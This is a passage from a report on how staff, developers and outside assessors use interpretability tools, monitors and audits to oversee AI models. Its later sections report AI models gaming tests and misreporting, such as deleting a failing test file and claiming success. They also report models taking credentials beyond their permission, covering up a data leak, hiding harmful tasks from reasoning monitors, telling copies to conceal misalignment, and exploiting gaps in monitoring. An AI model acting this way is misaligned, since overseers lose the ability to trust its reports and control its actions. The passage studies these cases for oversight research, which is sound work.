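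*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them report that practitioners lack expertise or training. That count includes work on fairness and privacy as well as explanations, but the review also finds that misreadings of explanation tools recur in studies from 2023 to 2025. Generative AI has made the gaps in expertise and training worse. Designers and policy staff told interviewers that generative models seemed more opaque than the classifiers they were used to.

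Training specialists to run the tools wouldn't fix all of this. Engineers often have no training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to turn a policy into instructions that engineers can follow. In the bank example, the engineer who found the nationality direction would have to explain to her product manager why 60 changed recommendations mattered. If she shows him only a probe's accuracy, he may not realise that she has found possible discrimination.

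Outside auditors have other needs. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Many had to collect their own data, which required skills such as writing software to gather a website's outputs and repairing it whenever the site changed. They also wanted clearer standards for what an audit should test. One described combining open-source tools for different criteria, which works only for someone who already knows what to look for.

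The researchers also catalogued audit tools, with 435 in the final version, according to Kun. An earlier version listed 390. More than 100 of those analysed how a system performs, a category that includes explanation tools, while only two were mainly for communicating audit results. Auditors therefore have plenty of software for producing findings but very little for presenting them to regulators or the people affected.

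### Courses and fellowships

Training in language model interpretability is closer to research training than to a course for compliance staff. One well-known example is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), an in-person programme in London that has typically run for four or five weeks and publishes its exercises online. Applicants need to be able to program in Python and know some linear algebra, probability and calculus.

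The course starts with the basics of neural networks. Participants then write a small transformer and look for simple circuits in a trained one. Later exercises cover activation patching, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. This order helps because someone who has built an attention head knows what a patch changes and is less likely to treat the tool's output as a direct report of what the model thinks.

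Most exercises of this kind reproduce a known result, so participants can compare their answer with the published one, but an overseer has no published answer to check against. Participants would get better practice if some exercises had no fault, or included a misleading feature label, because they would have to decide when to reject a finding.

Fellowships offer longer, less structured training. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, pairs each participant with an experienced mentor for about three months, and Anthropic runs a fellowship that lasts several months. Fellows do a research project and get regular criticism of their experiments. Places are few and competitive, so this route suits future researchers better than the hundreds of loan officers a bank might employ.

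For most other staff, learning on the job is more realistic. Deng and colleagues describe work that recommends mentoring, peer support and internal communities where staff discuss cases. A bank could have an experienced reviewer go through past decisions with a new one and point out which explanations turned out to be wrong. This would give the new reviewer some of the feedback that was missing from most experiments with human reviewers. But a mentor can pass on bad habits, such as judging an explanation by whether it seems plausible.

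Courses and fellowships usually report participants' ratings, research output and later jobs. These are reasonable measures for a programme that aims to train researchers, but they don't show whether graduates find more faults in a model than they would have before the training, or after spending the same weeks on black-box testing.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance in 2020 called *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. One of the six tasks it sets out is to prepare the staff who use an AI system's output to make decisions. Under the guidance, they should learn the basics of machine learning, the limits of the system, and how to avoid both relying on it too much and dismissing it too readily. They should also understand that the output is a statistical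 generalisation, which they have to weigh against the circumstances of the person the decision affects.

This advice addresses a real problem, since participants in the UK credit trial often accepted a decision because it followed the algorithm's rule. But the guidance doesn't set a minimum training length or require staff to pass a test. An organisation could satisfy it by giving a one-hour presentation and never find out whether anyone's judgement had improved.

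Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers will have to design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and override the system when necessary. The Act doesn't specify a qualification or a way to measure competence.

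The authority to act on an explanation matters as much as training. A loan officer may notice that an explanation rests on a false income figure, but this helps the applicant only if the officer can reverse the decision. The banking and human resources staff whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines, and training in SHAP wouldn't have made them more willing.

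The Act as adopted in 2024 also included a wider duty of "AI literacy", which required developers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough for their role. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy training. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the original wording may no longer apply to employers. Both versions concern general literacy, which is a much lower standard than the ability to judge an attribution graph.

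The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to staff their evaluations of the most serious risks with people who have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate, relevant publications or several years of experience can count as evidence of this expertise. Such credentials may be a sensible minimum, but many practitioners in the 2020 and 2024 experiments misread the tools despite having relevant backgrounds.

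### Checking the work of AI agents

When AI agents operate the tools, staff evaluate a written report instead of an attribution map or a list of features. They no longer choose the prompts or the baseline, and they may not see results the agent left out. They don't have to run the software, but they still need to understand the method well enough to notice what is missing.

The agent in the AuditBench experiments often left its tools unused and sometimes pursued false leads. A manager who reads in a report that the agent "had access to" a tool and found no problem could easily assume that the agent ran the tool and it detected nothing. Reviewers need the log of tool calls and the raw outputs as well as the report. They should also repeat at least one important result on the unaltered model.

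Checking every claim could take a long time. Suppose a team receives 100 reports with ten guesses each, and 36 of the reports contain one correct guess, about the AuditBench agent's success rate with chat alone. If each guess takes ten minutes to check, the team would spend about 167 hours confirming 36 findings, or 4.6 hours per finding. It would be better to train reviewers to rank claims by severity and ease of testing, and to have the agent supply a specific test with each claim.

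A well-written report may also make people less careful, as explanation charts seem to have done in the 2024 experiment. That experiment didn't test agents' investigation reports, so the size of any effect on overseers is unknown. An employer could measure it by inserting false findings into some reports and counting how many reviewers catch.

### Skills a reviewer needs

Documented errors are a better guide to what a course should cover than a list of software features. The table lists the skill needed to address each error.

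| Documented error | Source | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of 11 data scientists didn't question a spike at age 38 | Kaur, Nori and colleagues | Trace a surprising score back to the raw data |
| Eight of 11 missed that two inputs held the same information about education, which can make each look less important | Kaur, Nori and colleagues | Look for overlapping inputs and assess them together |
| Practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and justified their model with the ones they picked | Deng and colleagues | Choose the measure before seeing the results |
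| Some image maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the model | Adebayo and colleagues | Rerun the tool on a randomised copy |
| A verbalizer gave answers that it had learned itself and the target model didn't know | Li and colleagues | Compare the readout with what the tool produces without the activations |
| People who saw an algorithm's rule accepted more decisions that ignored relevant facts | Belton and colleagues | Judge the case before reading the explanation |
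| An agent pursued false confessions | Sheshadri and colleagues | Confirm a lead on the unaltered model |

A loan officer needs only some of these skills. She should be able to judge the case first and trace a score back to the applicant's file, but she doesn't need to know how to randomise a network. The engineer who investigates the model needs almost all of them, and her manager needs to know which checks the engineer should have run. An outside assessor with black-box access can't run the checks that depend on activations, but can ask the developer for the results.

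The remedies for these well-documented errors are largely untested. None of the studies described here randomly assigned staff to training in explanation tools and then counted the faults staff found. Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial, so their results show that a short tutorial isn't enough but not whether it helped. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed ran controlled experiments of any kind. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications about such tools and found that most evaluations examined whether people could use a tool, while few examined whether it changed how anyone developed AI.

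Employers also have to give trained staff time to use what they have learned. More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review report that companies prioritise other AI development over responsible AI work. Teams described launch schedules that left time only for superficial checks. A reviewer who knows to rerun a tool on a randomised model may still skip the test if the product launches the next day.

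## How developers use the tools on their own models

Outsiders learn how developers use explanation tools mainly from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to report how they tested them. Anthropic's cards from 2026 describe staff using the tools to find faulty training data, watch training runs, investigate incidents and test models before release. The company decides which cases to publish, and it ran many of the analyses on early versions that it never released. Readers therefore can't repeat the work or tell how many investigations produced no useful results.

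### Finding faults in training data

Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a geometry problem even though its own calculations came to 24. Anthropic found that the answer key wrongly listed 48, so training had rewarded that answer. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, and an activation oracle produced a similar explanation. This suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. However, anyone could have found the error in the key without these tools by checking it against the calculations.

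Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these autoencoders helped trace a language-switching fault in an early version of Opus 4.6 to its training data. Karvonen and colleagues found, however, that a description of the fault was enough to guess the cause.

In another investigation, a plain text search did better than the interpretability tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an investigation into whether post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had made the model more reckless. The researchers cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had versions of the model from before and after post-training continue them. After post-training, cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common.

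They then looked for internal changes that would explain this but had little success, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. Searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the behaviour worked in some cases, turning up examples that had directly rewarded similar actions.

Developers can also look for changes without suspecting a particular problem. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell most between saved versions of the model. Features for factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, as intended. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had also become more active across many tests, for no obvious reason. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had revealed a sharp rise in evaluation awareness, but the researchers saw no such warning sign in Opus 4.6. This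 is only mildly reassuring, because an autoencoder can't reveal changes in concepts it hasn't learned.

### Watching training runs

During the post-training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored activations on a larger scale than before:

1. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress.
2. Software regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
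3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline discarded groups in which the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a story about deception.
4. Staff read the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left out the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as it considered doing so. The result was a valid solution, so checking the output alone would have revealed no problem. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

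Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline revealed. This is the card's clearest evidence that an explanation tool changed what a developer did, but the card doesn't say how many problems staff fixed or how serious they were.

The tools sometimes disagreed. In one task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. The sparse autoencoder showed features for rule-breaking but none for a grader.

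Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder had never learned the relevant feature. Anthropic may be right, but the task's instructions mentioned a reward, so the idea of grading could have come from the prompt. The researchers didn't test whether thoughts of a grader had affected the model's behaviour. A reviewer would have seen the deletion itself in the log.

### Investigating reckless actions

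Anthropic staff also used early versions of Mythos Preview for their own programming, and some sessions went wrong. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the necessary credentials, so it searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features related to security risks and unsafe code were active as it did so. Neither the features nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong rather than just risky.

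The researchers tested the "unsafe and risky code" feature by steering. Reducing it made the model stop searching for credentials and work on the task by ordinary means. Increasing it strongly also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. In other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more common and a larger one made it less common. A developer therefore can't tell from a feature's label whether to increase or reduce it.

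Emotion-related directions also had unexpected effects. Adding directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while adding directions for frustration or paranoia made them less common. The model deliberated more with the frustration and paranoia directions, which probably explains the difference.

In a different session, some records in a database held the answer the model had to work out, and its instructions put those records off limits. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. The model wrote this plan in its reasoning trace, so developers could detect the cover-up without the activations. The activations showed no worrying features when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it first saw the answer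 by accident.

Anthropic says it hasn't seen such cover-ups in the final version. These analyses explained incidents that had already happened, and it isn't clear that they changed how Anthropic trained the model.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it, because the model may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. Some models write in their reasoning traces that they suspect a test. Anthropic uses explanation tools to look for cases where a model recognises a test but does not write that it has.

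For Mythos Preview, the researchers used transcripts of automated audits, in which an AI system puts the model through simulated scenarios. They first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. At the start of each model turn, a verbalizer described the activation on the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. The researchers then graded both the description and the model's text for signs of evaluation awareness.

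They found no signs of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card's results, splits the 7.6% into 6.5% where the awareness was only in the activations (unspoken), 0.8% where it was only in the text (spoken) and 0.3% where it was in both. Someone who read only the text would have found it in 1.1% of turns, about one in seven of those with clear signs.

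The breakdown also shows that the verbalizer clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model mentioned the test outright (0.3 of 1.1). It read a single token from before the response, so it may have missed tests that the model recognised only while writing. The true rate of unspoken awareness could therefore be higher than 6.5%.

False alarms seem less of a problem. As a control, the researchers applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions, and it indicated evaluation awareness in only seven. Anthropic warns that the rate might be higher in real situations with more at stake.

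The researchers also built a probe from the difference in average activations between prompts that announced a test and similar prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. They published four examples that both methods had flagged, but the 6.5% figure is based on the verbalizer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a figure of 16% for a different test, which gives Claude an opportunity to take destructive actions while programming. It counts the cases in which the autoencoder's explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness, and the model never mentioned being tested in any of them. It doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently in those cases, or that it suspects a test in 16% of its ordinary work. The published rates vary widely with the setting and with what the researchers counted:

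| Setting | Unit | Awareness in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, simulated audits | Turns | 6.5% (unspoken only) |
| Mythos Preview, simulated audits | Conversations | 28.7% (unspoken) |
| Mythos Preview, real programming sessions | Turns | 0.3% |
| Claude, test of destructive programming actions | Transcripts | 16% |
| Claude, SWE-bench Verified (a programming benchmark) | Problems | 26% |
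| Claude, real conversations from users who had agreed to share data | Transcripts | Less than 1% |

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

To find out whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed it by steering. During the audits of an early version of Mythos Preview, they subtracted each of three directions, which represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, they also subtracted directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

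Suppressing the test-related directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more often. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

The earlier experiment on Opus 4.6 had a similar result, although only one of its four directions had a substantial effect. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than in tests. Alternatively, it may spot misuse partly by recognising contrived requests, in which case the steering disabled a safeguard that would also work outside tests.

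In three tests that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under steering. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because in the blackmail test an activation oracle still found unspoken awareness of being tested at a fairly high rate after steering had almost eliminated spoken awareness. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the blackmail scenario was real.

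Anthropic has also tested whether natural language autoencoders help an auditor uncover a hidden motive. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic calls this a toy model of misalignment. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Even with the autoencoder, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, so an audit that finds no hidden motive is weak evidence that none exists.

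### Effects on release decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, an ability that ordinary performance tests had revealed. Anthropic used the interpretability results to help assess the model's alignment but did not cite them as the reason for the restriction. It also did not specify a rate of unspoken evaluation awareness that would have delayed a release.

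Claude Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, but Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "very low". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the assessment underestimated evaluation awareness and missed reasoning that the model doesn't write out. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. These criticisms give outsiders a reason to want a check that doesn't depend on Claude, though they don't show that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

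Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated the model was aware of breaking rules when it acted recklessly. Rates of evaluation awareness were again significant, with some of it unspoken. Anthropic still rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, as very low. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

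The rating changed in August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Months of evidence about unspoken awareness had not changed the rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low" later in September. In the August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

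Outsiders can dispute these ratings only with what Anthropic publishes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. But he complains that such ratings come down to intuition and that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed a threshold for biological risk. A published threshold for unspoken awareness would make it easier to tell whether an interpretability result had any influence.

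Developers can have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited software flaws, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed restrictions. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations affected, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It told the government agencies involved, so they can check parts of the account. Other readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal impact.

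### Monitoring reasoning traces

For routine monitoring, developers rely heavily on language models that read other models' transcripts. Reading transcripts costs far less than describing activations with a natural language autoencoder.

Anthropic tests its monitor with SHADE-Arena, which pairs ordinary tasks with hidden harmful ones. The researchers tell the model to complete both without arousing suspicion. When the monitor could read the reasoning trace, Mythos Preview completed the harmful task undetected in about 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. Given more time to reason, the older models mentioned the harmful task in their traces on nearly every attempt and the monitor caught them, but Mythos Preview kept it out of the trace.

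Other developers' models may also be getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI, which also monitors reasoning traces, reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning its traces were a poorer guide to its behaviour. Anthropic found the reasoning text of Mythos 5 denser and harder to read. The measurements aren't comparable, but both changes make it riskier to rely on traces alone.

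Training on traces can make them less reliable, so Anthropic tries to keep its reward signal from depending on them. During the training of Opus 4.6, a technical error made the signal depend on the trace in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training.

Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the wording of its reasoning traces. Researchers trained one copy of the base model on original traces from maths problems and another on paraphrased versions. Paraphrasing would have erased most hidden codes. The two copies performed about equally well, so the model probably didn't need a code to solve these problems. This doesn't show that its traces are complete, because a model can leave something out without encoding it.

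### Detecting rare events

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones, and one session in 10,000 is harmful. A million sessions then include 100 harmful ones. The detector catches 99 of them, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

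$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f(1-r)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $r$ is how often the event occurs. Here it is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999) = 0.0098.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, staff would spend about 1,683 hours, or 17 hours for every harmful session they confirm. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Real detectors can have much higher rates. Anthropic's monitor for SHADE-Arena raised false alarms on about 2% of harmless transcripts. The activation monitoring for Mythos Preview used a threshold that flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so the results needed further filtering before anyone read them.

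A second check helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Running such a detector, with the same accuracy, on the 10,098 flagged sessions would leave about 98 harmful sessions and 100 false alarms, so about half of the alarms would be right. But two detectors built from similar models and data will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller.

Google DeepMind has described a two-stage design of this kind for detecting misuse by Gemini's users. Its researchers reported in January 2026 that probes worked best when combined with a language model classifier, because probes take very little compute to run. Their work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. They also found that probes developed on short texts often failed on long ones, so a detector's error rates in testing may not hold in use.

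A detector's sensitivity is especially hard to measure for rare misbehaviour. A developer needs confirmed examples to know how many the detector misses, and it may have only a handful. It can plant more, but planted misbehaviour may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises on its own.

### Training on what the tools show

Developers disagree about whether to use interpretability tools to shape training or only to check the result. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic fixed some problems that its monitoring had exposed but never used feature activations directly as a reward. A developer could go further and penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception.

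The argument for training on signals from inside a model is that rewards based only on outputs are the same for two models that produce the same output for different reasons. In the file-deletion task, the emptied files were a valid solution, and only the activations gave a sign of a possible problem. Training on internal signals might correct the cause of a fault before it leads to visible harm. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, advocates using them to guide what models learn.

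The argument against using these tools in training is that a model may learn to produce better readings without behaving any better. For example, a deception probe reads one direction in the activations. Training can lower its score by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the same information to a direction the probe doesn't read. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same concern about natural language autoencoders, arguing that rewarding harmless-looking descriptions would make the autoencoders less useful for audits.

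OpenAI researchers observed something similar with reasoning traces in 2025. They penalised a model when its trace revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing its intention. The experiment used text rather than activations, so it doesn't prove that probes would fail in the same way, but training a model against a probe would create the same incentive to hide the intention.

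Both sides could be right about the same training run. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden fault and a probe detects it in eight of them. The developer trains those eight until the probe no longer reacts, which removes the fault from four and hides it in the other four. Training has helped, because six models now have the fault instead of ten. But the probe detects none of those six, so anyone who relies on it will conclude that all 100 are sound.

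Fixing a faulty training task after an alarm carries less of this risk, because the reward doesn't depend on the probe. Some risk remains if the developer keeps making changes until the alarms stop. A second tool kept out of training altogether would be a better check, as long as it doesn't read the same direction as the first. An outside assessor would need to know which tools influenced training before treating a clean result from any of them as independent evidence.

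## What outside assessors have been given and what they reported

Outside assessors rarely learn which tools influenced a model's training. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. In 2026 OpenAI gave a few assessors much more access, letting them work in its offices, read internal code and talk to staff. They found faults that OpenAI says it has fixed. They relied mostly on tests, reasoning traces and company records, and made little visible use of activations.

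### A risk report on four companies

METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and studies the risk of losing control of them. In a progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would assess whole companies instead of single models and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used these models internally.

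METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

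Each part of that conclusion needs different evidence. Capability tests can show whether an agent has the means. Opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring, which an assessor can learn about from documents and staff. Explanation tools could help most with motive, because an agent that breaks a rule by mistake may take the same actions as one that breaks it deliberately.

The report did well on two of the four steps of accountability, since METR identified a risk that outsiders couldn't have assessed without access to internal models and then told the public about it. Independent verification is harder because another group would need the same access. The consequences are also weak, because METR can't order a company to change anything, and a conclusion about agents at four companies puts less pressure on each than a finding about one named company would.

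### Tests before a model's release

METR has also assessed individual models, on terms that varied by model. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025. It asked whether the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and explicitly excluded the model's alignment and the risks of misuse. Readers who knew only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume the assessment was broader.

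METR received more information when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided raw reasoning traces, which it doesn't show to ordinary users, and had to approve the text of METR's report. OpenAI also told METR about incidents its monitoring caught during internal use. METR (2026) reports that these included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. In its own tests, METR observed that the model often reasoned about the evaluation environment.

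UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a related finding that OpenAI published itself. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. OpenAI's own staff and systems therefore made some of the most worrying discoveries about this model, and METR's contribution was partly to assess them and report them to the public.

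METR warned that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that traditional pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model against a probe.

OpenAI's right to approve the whole text weakens the report as a public document. It can give the company influence over the conclusions, whereas a right to remove trade secrets limits only what evidence readers see. Readers can't tell from the finished report whether OpenAI influenced the conclusions.

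Apollo Research also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in July, looking for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Because this finding is a comparison, it is only as reassuring as the evidence about the older models.

### Two investigations inside OpenAI

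In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

According to METR's report, published in August, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for the six days would have had about seven seconds for each one. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

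The investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers. A log of commands shows what agents did, while their messages and written reasoning can indicate why. But Anthropic's experiments with Claude showed that such text can omit something that influenced the model, so the conclusion about the attack's purpose is less certain than the record of the attack.

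METR and Redwood carried out a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions.

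Of all these engagements, this review has the clearest link between a finding and a repair. The researchers found faults that OpenAI's staff had apparently missed. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The two organisations couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers couldn't judge how much was missing.

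Access to code and staff was valuable here because the fault was in the software around the models. An attribution graph of a model would not have revealed this gap in the monitoring system.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can impose penalties that METR can't. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before METR investigated it, so the lawsuit isn't evidence that METR's investigation led to a sanction.

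### Editing the reasoning trace

Apollo's work with OpenAI is the clearest example of what an outside group can learn from reasoning traces. In 2025 the two organisations tested a training method meant to reduce covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that, across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell after the training from 13.0% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

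The models often wrote in their reasoning traces that they were probably being tested, and the training made these remarks more explicit. The low rates could therefore mean that the models had become more honest, or that they had become better at recognising tests.

To test whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning traces. Removing evaluation awareness from o3's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding it lowered the rate. This is evidence that the written awareness affected behaviour, whereas counting how often a model mentions tests would have shown only a correlation.

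The experiment resembles Anthropic's steering of evaluation awareness, except that the researchers changed text instead of activations. An assessor can do this without the model's weights, but needs raw reasoning traces and a way to make the model continue from an edited trace.

The rate in real use may differ from 24.2%. Editing a trace can still leave awareness in the activations, so the true effect could be larger. The edits might also have changed the behaviour by making the reasoning less natural. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. Some of the traces already contained odd terms whose meaning was unclear.

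OpenAI took part in designing and running this research, so it was closer to a collaboration than to an audit. Afterwards, OpenAI renewed its partnership with Apollo and said it was expanding its own team to improve measurement and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists later joint work, including a finding that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

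In early 2026, Apollo did preliminary testing on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model reports that Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but that the model very often mentioned being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These would have taken a long time, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

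This decision was more informative than a clean result, because a developer could have quoted a clean result as reassurance. However, the decision had no visible effect on the release. With access to activations and enough time, Apollo could have tried the steering experiments that Anthropic ran on the same model, although those were also inconclusive.

### What open training data adds

The Olmo models come from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes their training data as well as their weights. The interpretability company Goodfire has worked with Ai2 on these models. Because the data is open, an investigator who finds a fault can search for the training examples that caused it, remove them and retrain the model to see whether the fault disappears.

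In the bank example, suppose the engineer's probe shows that nationality affects 60 of 1,000 recommendations, and a search of the training data turns up 400 conversations in which the assistant treats foreign applicants more harshly. If she retrains the model without those conversations and the number drops to 5, they were probably the main cause. If it stays near 60, she has to keep looking. Another team with the same data and enough computing power could repeat the investigation.

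Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the wrong answer key or the unexpected replies in Russian against the training data, because they don't have it.

Even with open data, it is unclear how much the interpretability tool contributed, because a plain text search might have found the same examples, as it sometimes did for Mythos Preview. A fair test on Olmo would give one team the data and an ordinary search program, and another team the same data plus a tool that reads activations. Ai2 was also a willing partner for Goodfire, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when a developer has something to lose from the result.

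### The agreements of November 2026

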